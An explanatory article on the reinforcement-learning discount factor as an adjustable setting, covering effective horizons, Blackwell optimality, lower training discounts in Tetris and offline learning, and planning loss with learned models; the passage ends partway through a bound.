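# The discount factor as an adjustable setting in reinforcement learning

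## What the discount factor does, and why it can be read in two ways

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward over time. Almost every version of the method uses a number between 0 and 1, called the discount factor or γ (gamma), to set how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. Textbooks often define γ as part of the task, along with its rules and rewards, but practitioners mostly treat it as a setting they can adjust. They lower it when learning is unstable or raise it partway through training, and many of them score the finished program with no discount.

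### The parts of the problem

The learner is the *agent* and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* (in chess, the position on the board) and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then gives the agent a *reward*, a single number, and moves to a new state. If the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a *Markov decision process*. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, though some tasks never finish.

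The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a mapping from states to the probability of each action, and in modern systems a neural network usually does the mapping. The *return* is what the agent tries to make large. Counting from the present step, it is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

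where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full. At γ = 0 only r₀ counts, and the usual word for such an agent is *myopic*.

A *value function* estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state. In the formula, the terms after r₀ add up to the return from the next step, multiplied by γ. So the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and most algorithms learn from it. After each step, the program adds the reward it got to γ times its estimate for the new state, then moves its estimate for the previous state towards that sum. Correcting one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*. It is much faster than waiting for the full return, but an error in the later estimate carries over into the earlier one in proportion to γ.

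With a few hundred states, the program can keep a table with one value for each. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for that, so the program needs *function approximation*, which uses a formula or a network to turn any screen into a value. The approximation cannot fit every state exactly, and an adjustment that improves the estimate for one screen also shifts the estimates for others.

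### How far ahead a discount reaches

An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the return is 10, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows, and an undiscounted agent would collect the same amount in ten steps. This is why 1/(1−γ) is commonly treated as the *effective horizon*, a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still count. A reward's weight falls gradually with distance and doesn't drop to zero at the horizon, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight.

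The *half-life*, the number of steps after which a reward counts half as much, is easier to picture. It equals ln 2 / ln(1/γ). Hutter (2006) gives both formulas in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, but calls the half-life the "effective horizon" and 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". Hutter estimates that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
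|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 231 | 0.74 |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 2,310 | 0.97 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9997, a change of about one percent, lengthens the horizon more than thirtyfold. How long a step lasts depends on the task. OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that OpenAI (2018) trained to play the video game Dota 2, acts on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second. At that rate, γ = 0.998 gives a half-life of 46 seconds, and γ = 0.9997 gives one of five minutes. For a program that acted once a day, γ = 0.9997 would give a half-life of more than six years.

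Changing the discount factor can change which action is best, even when the rewards and delays stay the same. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately, while action B gives a reward of 2 after three steps and nothing before then. The return from A is 1 and the return from B is 2γ³, so B is better only if 2γ³ > 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.794. At γ = 0.7, B's return is 0.69, so the agent should take A. At γ = 0.9, B's return is 1.46, so the agent should take B.

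Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of this that never ends. The agent can stay where it is and collect a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 at every step. Staying has the higher return exactly when ε > γᴴ. With ε = 0.01, a walk of 100 steps has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.955, and a walk of 1,000 steps only if γ is above about 0.995. A discount factor high enough for one task can therefore be too low for another, and a designer who does not know how long the longest worthwhile walk is cannot safely pick γ in advance.

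### Reasons to count γ as part of the task

The simplest reason is that people often prefer reward sooner. Money received now can earn interest, and at 5% per step, a payment one step away is worth 1/1.05 of the same payment today, which gives a γ of about 0.952. The formula describes humans and animals less well. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points to measurements in which they often discount less steeply over long delays than any single γ allows. That is evidence against γ as a model of psychology, but a designer can still specify it as the preference the agent should serve.

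Discounting can also account for the chance that an episode ends early, even if later rewards matter just as much as earlier ones. Suppose that after every step the episode continues with probability γ and otherwise stops. The chance that it is still running k steps from now is γᵏ, so a reward due at that point contributes γᵏ times its size to the expected total. The expected *undiscounted* total is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted return. The average length of such an episode is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is also the effective horizon. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) extends the equivalence to any distribution of lengths with a finite mean, where the weight on step h is the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps. If a robot has a one percent chance of breaking down at each step, γ = 0.99 is its actual probability of continuing.

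Another argument for treating γ as part of the problem comes from how the problem is defined. In the A/B example, the states, actions and rewards alone do not determine which action is right. *Reinforcement Learning Tutorial 7, Week 8* (Andreadis and Herrmann, 2025), a teaching document from the University of Edinburgh, points out that a Markov decision process without γ no longer fully defines the problem to solve. Yet Richard Bellman's original 1957 definition did not include γ. The tutorial's answer to whether γ belongs to the problem or to the training is "arguably, both".

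### Reasons to count it as part of the algorithm

Without a discount, the return of a task that never ends can be infinite, and two policies with infinite returns cannot be ranked by return. Any γ below 1 keeps the return finite as long as the rewards are bounded.

Discounting also ensures that repeatedly applying the Bellman equation for a fixed policy leads to a single answer, whatever the starting guess. If two guesses at the state values differ by at most d, applying the equation once to both leaves a gap of at most γd, because the immediate rewards are identical and γ multiplies the next-state values. After n rounds, the gap is at most γⁿd. Guaranteeing that the gap has shrunk to one percent of its original size takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 15,300 at γ = 0.9997. At γ = 1 the guarantee disappears. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to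 Discounted MDPs*, observe that in some applications γ is an artificial parameter used only to secure convergence or to control the variance of the estimates that the algorithm learns from.

This proof applies to values stored in tables, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists as a practical pitfall the assumption that such convergence carries over to neural networks. With function approximation, the case for a lower γ is mostly empirical. Defazio and Graepel (2014), in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, trained agents with linear value functions on five Atari games and varied γ. Values from 0.5 to 0.9 and above 0.9999 did badly, and γ = 1 caused convergence problems. The best value differed considerably between games. A lower γ had also helped programs learn to play Tetris, whose score is not discounted.

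More recent work finds the same tension. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) studies agents that adjust another algorithm's settings while it runs. With two of its reward designs, higher discount factors gave better policies, especially on larger problems, but learning became less stable. Zhao writes that γ should ideally come from the task, but that with neural networks a lower γ generally gives steadier results even when the objective has no discounting, which makes it unclear what γ is.

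### Two discount factors instead of one

Much of the blur goes away once there are two symbols. The *evaluation discount*, γ_eval, is the one by which somebody judges the finished policy. The *training discount*, γ_train, is the one inside the learning algorithm. The reasons from time preference and from the chance of ending are reasons about γ_eval, and the ones from convergence and stability are about γ_train. Nothing forces the two to be equal, and in some actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value function side by side, they differ by design. (Labels vary in the literature. Andreadis and Herrmann attach "γ_eval" to the smaller discount used in training, the reverse of the usage here.)

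Atari games are the standard illustration. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes how researchers use the Arcade Learning Environment, the usual collection of Atari test games. The algorithms discount rewards, but the papers report the average undiscounted reward per episode, so γ_eval = 1. A common training value is 0.99, which *Relative Value Learning* (2026) still used for all 49 of its games. Agents normally make one decision every four frames, or 15 a second, so the half-life at 0.99 is under five seconds of play. A bonus one minute away therefore gets about 1/8,500 of its full weight in training, but counts in full in the final score.

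Castro calls the reported score "a different objective" from the one that most agents optimise, says this may be desirable as a kind of test, and asks researchers to state both discounts. The request seems right, because if one algorithm produces two policies under two different discounts, neither policy is better until somebody fixes a γ_eval. Many Atari agents also train on rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1, while their reported scores use unclipped rewards, so a low score with a discount of 0.99 does not by itself show that the horizon was too short.

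Designers sometimes say explicitly that the evaluation measure guides their choice of γ. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how to choose practice tasks for an agent, counts success as reaching a goal, with no discount. It reports trials with γ set to 0.995, 0.999 and 1. Training at 1 hurt performance substantially, and the other two values led to similar final success rates. The study used 0.999 because it is closer to the undiscounted measure. Most of the tuning comparisons used a single random seed, so they are weak evidence about the best γ, but the choice illustrates the practice of setting γ as close to γ_eval as training allows.

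### When the exact value stops mattering

In the A/B example, the policy that training gives depends only on whether the discount factor is above or below 0.794. Training at 0.8, 0.9 or 0.999 gives the same policy, which is also the best one by an undiscounted score. The general idea is called *Blackwell optimality*, after the statistician David Blackwell. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1.

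Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, and Grand-Clément and Petrik retell the proof. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations, so the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or equal at only finitely many points. It is enough to compare policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these, so there is a last crossing point below 1, after which the ranking stays the same. For A and B, the curves are 1 and 2γ³, which cross once.

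Blackwell optimality is stricter than optimising the long-run average reward, which ignores what happens in any finite period and so lets an agent waste its first million steps. It can also break ties between policies that are equally good at γ = 1. In Zhao's example, an agent that receives 1 for reaching a goal has a reason to hurry under any discount factor between 0 and 1, but not at γ = 1. Denis calls every discount factor below the Blackwell threshold myopic, however close to 1 it is.

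Setting γ_train to 0.999999 is not always enough, because the threshold can be even closer to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightens the known limits on where the threshold can fall. It also reviews earlier results, including tasks with n states and some randomness in which the effective horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2 to the power n/3, or roughly a billion steps for 90 states. These are worst cases, and the threshold may be much lower in ordinary tasks. But the running time of standard solution methods also grows with 1/(1−γ), so a large safety margin can require much more computation.

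The other problem is estimation error. At γ = 0.8, action B is worth 1.024 and action A is worth 1, so an agent whose estimates are off by 0.03 may still take A. Denis shows that this can happen on long tasks even when the designer knows the threshold exactly, because the good and bad policies can differ in value by less than the error in the learned estimates.

### Three places where a horizon can sit

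Besides the horizons in the designer's measure of success and in the training algorithm, there is a third in the trained agent's behaviour, the delay over which its choices respond to consequences. A policy maps states to actions and need not contain γ. If an accurately trained agent takes B over A, an observer can infer only that its training discount was above 0.794.

OpenAI Five shows all three. Its designers wanted it to win matches, which last about 45 minutes. By the end of the run, the training algorithm used a half-life of five minutes. OpenAI saw the networks give up gold in the short term to group together, attack towers and control the map, and concluded that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon". That is plausible, but the behaviour doesn't establish it. A network could have learned, one situation at a time, that attacking towers leads to reward, and kept attacking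 them after the later reward was removed. To measure the agent's own horizon, someone would have to change the size or delay of the later reward and see whether the agent's choices change.

Suppose such a test found an agent that weighs consequences up to some delay and neglects later ones. The agent might only want reward within that delay, or it might use the horizon as a tool, which it would lengthen or shorten if doing so brought more of something else. Designers use γ_train as a tool when they tune it to improve a score that has a different discount or none. Trained agents may or may not treat their own horizons the same way, and we couldn't tell from a single choice between A and B.

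## Tetris and value learning: a lower discount to reduce estimation error

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall onto a board ten squares wide, and a row disappears when the player fills it. Most researchers use a version that gives one point per cleared line, whenever it is cleared, so the evaluation discount is 1. But in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008), Petrik and Scherrer found that a program trained with a discount between 0.84 and 0.88 cleared about five times as many lines as the same program trained with a discount of 1.

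### The experiment

The program learned by *approximate value iteration*. It estimated the value of each of the roughly 2²⁰⁰ board positions as a weighted sum of features, such as column heights, height differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes. In each round it applied the Bellman equation to its current estimates and refitted the weights to the results. To play, it chose the placement of the falling piece with the highest estimated return.

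Petrik and Scherrer tried six training discounts from 0.8 to 1. For each one, they repeated the learning 10 times, tested the policies on 100 games as learning went on, and measured the undiscounted number of lines cleared. The average was about 4,000 lines a game with γ_train = 1 and a little over 20,000 with γ_train from 0.84 to 0.88. The best results from this family of methods at the time were around 6,000.

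A line takes 2.5 pieces on average, so a game of 20,000 lines lasts about 50,000 pieces. The effective horizon at γ = 0.88 is about eight pieces. Rewards more than a few dozen pieces away had almost no effect on training, yet the program's games lasted more than a thousand times longer than that. The low discount probably works because a low stack with few holes makes lines easier to clear soon and also keeps the game going. Where near and distant rewards conflict, as in Denis's 100-step walk to a place with a larger reward, a discount of 0.88 would give the wrong policy.

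### Discount error and approximation error

To explain the result, Petrik and Scherrer bound the loss by the sum of two errors. The loss is the gap in value at γ_eval between the best possible policy and the learned one. The *discount error* is the difference between the best achievable values at γ_eval and γ_train. The *approximation error* is the gap in value at γ_train between the best policy for γ_train and the learned one. The bound holds if rewards are never negative, because a policy's value at γ_eval is then at least as large as its value at γ_train.

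If R is the largest reward available in one step, the bound on the discount error is

discount error ≤ R (γ_eval − γ_train) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ_train)).

The right-hand side equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ_train). It shrinks to zero as γ_train rises to γ_eval.

The bound on the approximation error starts from a standard textbook result, which multiplies the largest error in any one round of fitting by 2γ_train/(1−γ_train)². Errors grow this much because each round of bootstrapping passes on the errors of the round before, and because the policy then acts on the faulty estimates at every step. Petrik and Scherrer also assume that the fitting error in one round is at most a fraction ε of the largest possible value, R/(1−γ_train). Together these give

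approximation error ≤ 2 γ_train ε R / (1 − γ_train)³.

This bound rises steeply as γ_train approaches 1. In the paper's worked example, γ_eval is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so each round of fitting can be wrong by one percent of the largest possible value. With R = 1, the bounds are as follows.

| γ_train | Discount error, at most | Approximation error, at most | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
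| 0.5 | 8.00 | 0.08 | 8.08 |
| 0.7 | 6.67 | 0.52 | 7.19 |
| 0.774 | 5.58 | 1.34 | 6.92 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 |

Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the lowest point:

γ_train = (2ε + 1) − √((2ε + 1)² + 2ε − 1).

For ε = 0.01 this is 1.02 − √0.0604, or about 0.774. (Petrik and Scherrer, describing their plot, put it at roughly 0.8, and the curve is nearly flat between the two.)

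The formula does not contain γ_eval, because raising γ_eval adds the same amount to the sum at every γ_train and so does not move the minimum. In this analysis, the best training discount depends only on how badly the features fit the values, up to a ceiling of γ_eval. With ε = 0.001 the formula gives 0.925, so there is no reason to train below 0.9 when γ_eval = 0.9. Training below γ_eval helps only when ε exceeds (1−γ_eval)²/(2(1+2γ_eval)), which is about 0.0018 for γ_eval = 0.9.

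### Why the bounds do not explain the gain

Petrik and Scherrer say that these bounds are too loose to account for the Tetris scores. The table's bound of 18, for example, is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 10 when γ_eval = 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1.

The approximation error can never exceed a constant divided by (1−γ_train), because no policy can earn more than R/(1−γ_train). The standard bound on this error grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ_train), so it must greatly overstate the error when γ_train is close to 1. For a version of blackjack with a discount factor of 0.999, Petrik and Scherrer estimate that the standard bound could be up to 1,000 times too high. If the true approximation error grows only in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ_train), lowering the discount factor may add as much discount error as it removes in approximation error.

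They therefore offer another explanation, based on sparse rewards. A Tetris program scores a point only about every 2.5 pieces, but its value estimates can be wrong at every step. Lowering the discount should then reduce the accumulated estimation errors by more than it reduces the reward the program is trying to predict. Their theorem for this case replaces γ with γ^q in the bound on discount error, apart from a constant that covers the rewards near the start. Here q is the minimum average spacing between rewards. In a toy problem with seven states in a row, lowering the discount looked better with a single reward than with random rewards in every state, which is consistent with this explanation.

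The argument seems right about the direction of the effect but is less convincing about its size. For an assumed γ_eval of 0.99, the theorem predicts a gain from lowering the discount by 0.1 or more once the approximation error reaches about 0.4/(1−γ). That is also roughly the discounted return of a program that clears one line every 2.5 pieces forever, so the predicted gain requires errors about as large as the maximum possible return. Petrik and Scherrer recommend using the theory only to guess that a lower discount will help, then finding the value by trial.

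### Later Tetris programs kept the short horizon and dropped the discount

Scherrer returned to Tetris with Gabillon and Ghavamzadeh in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (2013). They trained with γ = 1, and their best policy averaged 51 million lines a game. Their algorithm takes a sample of boards, tries every placement of the piece, plays on for a few moves after each, and searches directly for policy weights that pick the placements with the best outcomes. Such a policy only has to rank the placements correctly, without predicting how many lines will follow. The researchers conjecture that in Tetris good policies are much easier to represent than accurate values.

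Their comparison on a half-height board supports this. With nine well-chosen features, a value-based method cleared 400 lines, or 800 with some extra features. The *cross-entropy method*, which plays games with many random sets of weights and resamples around the best ones, cleared 3,000, and the new algorithm cleared 4,300. The features also mattered. The gap was much smaller with the 22 older features that most value-based work had used, where the cross-entropy method cleared 500 lines and the value-based method 350.

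Searching over policies alone was not enough either. Gabillon and colleagues list two earlier programs that improved a policy step by step with the older features. These programs scored about 6,800 and 14,000 lines, below the 20,000 that Petrik and Scherrer reached with a low discount. Comparisons between papers are rough, though. Algorta and Şimşek (2019) warn in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* that small changes to the game's implementation cause very large differences in score.

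The successful programs still used a short horizon. A simpler variant of the 2013 algorithm uses no value function. It counts the lines cleared during a short playout at full weight and ignores everything later. With playouts of no more than about ten moves, it reached 12 million lines on the standard board. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration and its Application to the Game of Tetris* (Scherrer, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) concludes from the small-board results that playouts of about five moves already identify good placements fairly accurately.

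A low discount and a short playout both keep poor estimates of the distant future from affecting the choice of move. The low discount does this for algorithms that have to rely on a value function. Tetris programs of another design do well without a low discount, so it looks like a remedy for one class of algorithm. It is less clear how much it could have improved those algorithms, because the 2013 comparison used γ = 1 and so did not combine the better features with a lower discount.

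### A lower discount as a penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that lowering the discount in *temporal-difference learning*, which bootstraps one step at a time, is equivalent to adding a penalty. This kind of penalty, called a *regulariser*, makes a model fit its data less closely, in the hope that it will do better on new cases.

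Let s be the current state, s′ the next one, r the reward, V the estimated value, θ the weights and α the size of the learning step. The update is

θ ← θ + α [r + γ_train V(s′) − V(s)] ∇V(s),

where ∇V(s) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise V(s). Writing γ_train as γ_eval − (γ_eval − γ_train) splits the update into two pieces:

α [r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s)] ∇V(s) − α (γ_eval − γ_train) V(s′) ∇V(s).

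The first piece is the ordinary update at the discount the designer cares about. The second lowers V(s) when the estimated value of the next state, V(s′), is positive, and lowers it more when V(s′) is larger. It raises V(s) when V(s′) is negative. Neighbouring states usually have similar values, so overall the second piece pulls estimates towards zero, and the largest ones the most.

Suppose γ_eval is 0.99, the reward is 0 and both states have an estimated value of 10. The ordinary update has an error of 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. Training at 0.9 gives an error of 9 − 10 = −1, which lowers the estimate ten times as much. If both states had an estimated value of 1, the error at 0.9 would be only −0.1.

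The extra piece contains the value of s′ but the gradient of s, so in general it is not exactly the gradient of a penalty. Amit and colleagues get an exact match by factoring γ_train/γ_eval out of the whole update. What remains is an update at γ_eval with rewards multiplied by γ_eval/γ_train and a smaller learning step, plus a penalty of

(γ_eval − γ_train)/(2γ_train) × V(s)².

Starting from the same weights, learning with a discount factor of 0.99 produces the same weights at every step as learning with 0.9 if the rewards are 10% larger, the learning step is about 9% smaller, and there is a penalty of 0.05 times the squared value. Any benefit comes from damping accidental errors. If a program has seen a state only twice and got lucky both times, its estimate will be too high, and bootstrapping will pass the excess on to other states. The penalty reduces the excess, but it also makes correct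 large values too small.

### When the penalty helped

Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated 16-square grid worlds, with γ_eval = 0.99. A lower training discount substantially reduced the error in the estimated values when there was little data. It also helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and when the process mixed slowly, meaning that the agent took a long time to move between parts of the grid. A short sample from a slowly mixing process misses much of the grid, so value estimates based on it are less reliable.

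They had correctly predicted that the penalty would work better on evenly spread data. When values are stored in a table, the penalty applies to a state each time it appears in the data, so rarely visited states receive little penalty and unvisited states receive none. But an ordinary L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights regardless of visits, also worked better on such data, so the result doesn't show that the uneven penalty was the reason.

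On the grids, the L2 penalty improved results about as much as a lower discount. When the data coverage is even and the values are stored in a table, the two methods are mathematically equivalent once the rewards and the learning step are adjusted. Using both could improve the learned policies considerably more than using either alone.

The continuous-control tests trained simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator using TD3, an actor-critic algorithm. Amit and colleagues allowed at most 200,000 steps of experience, repeated each setting with 20 random seeds and measured total reward with no discount. At 200,000 steps, training with a discount factor of around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values generally worked better, such as 0.8 for Ant, a four-legged robot. The L2 penalty, tested with γ fixed at 0.999, did better than a lower discount factor on some tasks and worse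 on others. Results varied so much between tasks that Amit and colleagues recommend searching for γ separately for each environment and amount of data.

### The penalty is strongest where the data are best

*The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) studied programs that estimate from data how each action changes the state. In these programs, lowering the discount has the same effect on the best policy as adding imaginary observations to the real ones, with the same imaginary outcomes for every state and action. A drawback is that an action tried more often also gets more imaginary observations, (γ_eval − γ_train)/γ_train for each real one. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ_train = 0.9, an action tried 10 times gets one imaginary observation and an action tried 1,000 times gets 100.

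A sensible correction would do the opposite and fade as real data came in. The group found that adding a fixed number of imaginary observations to every action led to better policies in two of three small test worlds and similar ones in the third. (Overfitting to a learned model is a subject of its own.)

In the extended version, *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024), Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues prove a corresponding result for programs that learn values without a model. A lower discount gives the same best policy as averaging every next-state value with a single constant, so the agent plans as if its options were closer in value than the data suggest. This agrees with the penalty that Amit and colleagues derived. Rathnam and colleagues tried to fix the unevenness by giving each state and action its own amount of averaging, based partly on how much data it had. This worked well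 with a model and needed no tuning. Without a model, it did worse than a single fixed setting, so this kind of value learning still lacks a good replacement for lowering the discount.

### Learning from a fixed set of data

The problem of thin data is most severe in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. If it overestimates an action that the record barely covers, it cannot try the action and correct the estimate. Most offline algorithms therefore include some form of pessimism about such actions.

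Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound with the same trade-off as in Tetris. One term is Petrik and Scherrer's discount error. The other is proportional to 1/(1−γ_train)² and to √(c/N), where N is the amount of data and c is larger when the data cover good behaviour poorly. Less data or worse coverage therefore favours a lower discount. They also prove that a lower discount is a kind of pessimism, because it gives the same optimal values, up to a constant, as planning for the worst case in a world where the agent's action sometimes has no effect and the next state is unpredictable.

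The experiments used 50 recordings of moderately skilled robot control plus up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. They compared the usual training discount of 0.99 with a lower one, 0.95 in most cases and 0.9 in a few, using three offline algorithms with their own safeguards (TD3+BC, BCQ and COMBO). The scores are averages over three random seeds on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

| Robot and algorithm | Random fragments added | Score at 0.99 | Score at the lower discount |
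|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 0 | 52.8 | 40.3 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 100 | 1.0 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, COMBO | 0 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| HalfCheetah, COMBO | 100 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, the lower discount reduced scores by about ten points with clean data but prevented a near-total collapse with contaminated data. On HalfCheetah, scores did not collapse, so the lower discount had little to prevent. The best discount rose as Hu and colleagues added data. It also rose when they strengthened the algorithm's other safeguards, as one would expect if those safeguards and a lower discount partly serve the same purpose.

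Some of the largest gains came from an algorithm with several value networks but no other offline safeguard. On a task with a simulated hand and a pen, it scored 3.6 at γ = 0.99 and 97.1 at γ = 0.95. On a task that required moving a ball, it scored below 1 at both values. Hu and colleagues say that lowering the discount still performs worse than the best offline algorithms, because the same discount applies to every state and action regardless of how well the data cover it.

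The theory is also unsettled about sparse rewards. In Petrik and Scherrer's analysis, sparse rewards favour a lower discount because they reduce the discount error, while in Hu and colleagues' analysis they favour a higher one because they reduce the estimation error. Both effects may be real, and which one is larger would depend on the task. In maze tests with a reward only at the goal, a discount of 0.98 did clearly better than 0.99 in the largest maze (45.7 against 37.8) and about the same in the smallest.

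### Recent cases on both sides

Work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't support a general rule of lowering γ when learning is difficult. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses TD3 to move a crystal's atoms into a stable arrangement. A lower γ did better when the agent explored with little random noise, but a higher γ gave steadier learning and better results when there was a lot of noise. The paper's explanation is that a higher γ makes the agent rely less on noisy immediate feedback. That is possible, but a higher γ also lets more of the later noise into the estimate.

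The best discount can also depend on how the designer writes the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, training discounts of 0.9998 and 1 were the two most robust settings on three of four problem sizes when the rewards were rescaled. When the rewards were instead shifted by an amount that adapted to the problem, the default of 0.99 gave the most effective learning. With rescaled rewards, the main obstacle was too short a horizon, which a lower discount would have shortened further.

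*AdaGamma* (2026) instead lets the discount vary with the state. It includes a deployment at the delivery company JD Logistics, where the program chose which coupons to offer customers. This approach differs somewhat from the repair that Rathnam and colleagues had in mind. Their equivalence holds only if the discount is the same in every state, because the added constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only in that case. A discount that differs between states can change which policy is best even with perfect data, so it may alter the task as well as the amount of regularisation.

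## Planning with a model learned from little data

Some reinforcement learning programs estimate a *model* of their environment, which contains the expected reward for every state and action and the probability of each next state. They then compute a policy from the model, which is called *planning*. In Tetris, the errors came from features that could not fit the true values, but errors can also come from too little data. A program with only a few states can store its model exactly and plan in it perfectly, and still get a bad policy because it has tried each action only a handful of times. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a lower training discount, γ_train, can help here too. They attribute this to γ_train limiting how many different policies planning can produce.

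### Planning loss

The agent observes some transitions, sets each probability in its model to the observed frequency, and uses γ_train to find the policy that would be best if the model were true. It then acts in the real environment, where its score is calculated with γ_eval. The *planning loss* is the largest gap in any state between the value of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy, both measured in the real environment with γ_eval. If the model were perfect, the only reason to plan with γ_train below γ_eval would be to save computation.

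With an imperfect model, a long horizon magnifies the effect of errors about where actions lead. Suppose an action takes the agent to a high-reward region half the time and a low-reward region otherwise, the agent then stays there, and the high-reward region gives 1 more reward per step. If the agent tries the action twice, it has a one in four chance of reaching the high-reward region both times, and its model will then put the probability at 1 instead of 0.5. The agent therefore overestimates the action's value by 0.5γ/(1−γ), which is 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the immediate rewards of two actions differ by at most 1, so at γ = 0.99 this error easily outweighs any such difference.

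Planning also looks for the policy with the highest estimated value, so it tends to favour actions whose value it overestimates. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call this *planner overfitting* in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### A longer horizon allows more policies

Jiang and colleagues fix the states, actions and rewards, and let the transition probabilities vary freely. At a given γ, only some policies are optimal under at least one choice of probabilities, and Π(γ) denotes the set of these policies. If the agent knows the rewards, planning at γ always produces a policy from Π(γ), however wrong the model's transition probabilities are.

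Their Theorem 1 describes how this set changes with γ. At γ = 0 it contains a single policy, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. If some state has a lower maximum reward than another, then for γ close enough to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Jiang and colleagues call this "almost all" policies, though with 10 states and 2 actions the theorem guarantees only 256 out of 1,024.

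The proof that the sets are nested uses self-loops. Take a policy that is optimal at γ in some environment, and a higher discount γ′. Build a second environment in which the agent stays where it is with probability α at every step, collecting the reward for its state and action again, and otherwise moves as before. If T averages values over the next states of the original environment, a policy's value V′ in the new one satisfies

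V′ = R + γ′ [(1−α) T V′ + α V′].

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − γ′α gives

V′ = R/(1−γ′α) + [γ′(1−α)/(1−γ′α)] T V′.

Setting α = (1 − γ/γ′)/(1 − γ) makes the factor in square brackets equal to γ. The equation is then the original Bellman equation with every reward multiplied by the constant (1−γ)/(1−γ′). This scaling doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the policy that was optimal at γ is optimal at γ′ in the new environment. For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, α is about 0.91, so the agent moves about once in eleven steps, and all values are ten times as large.

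The last part of the theorem also has a proof by construction. Two states are inescapable, one with the highest reward and one with a lower maximum reward. In every other state, one action leads to the better of these two and all the others lead to the worse. When γ is close to 1, the endless difference in reward outweighs anything the agent could earn on the way, so the optimal policy takes the action that leads to the better state. The builder of the environment can choose that action freely in every state except these two, so nearly any policy can be made optimal.

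The theorem does not rule out a sudden jump at some γ in the number of policies that can be optimal, which would make the discount a crude control. To check for one, Arumugam and colleagues fixed a reward function for 10 states and 2 actions, then generated random transition probabilities until 5,000 in a row produced no new optimal policy. The count rose gradually, from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99 by their fitted formula. The true counts are probably higher, because random sampling will miss policies that are optimal only under unusual transitions.

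### A bound with two terms

Theorem 2 turns the policy count into a bound. Suppose the agent has n samples of every state-action pair, and knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R (γ_eval − γ_train) / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ_train)) + [2R/(1−γ_train)²] √( ln(2|S||A||Π(γ_train)|/δ) / (2n) ).

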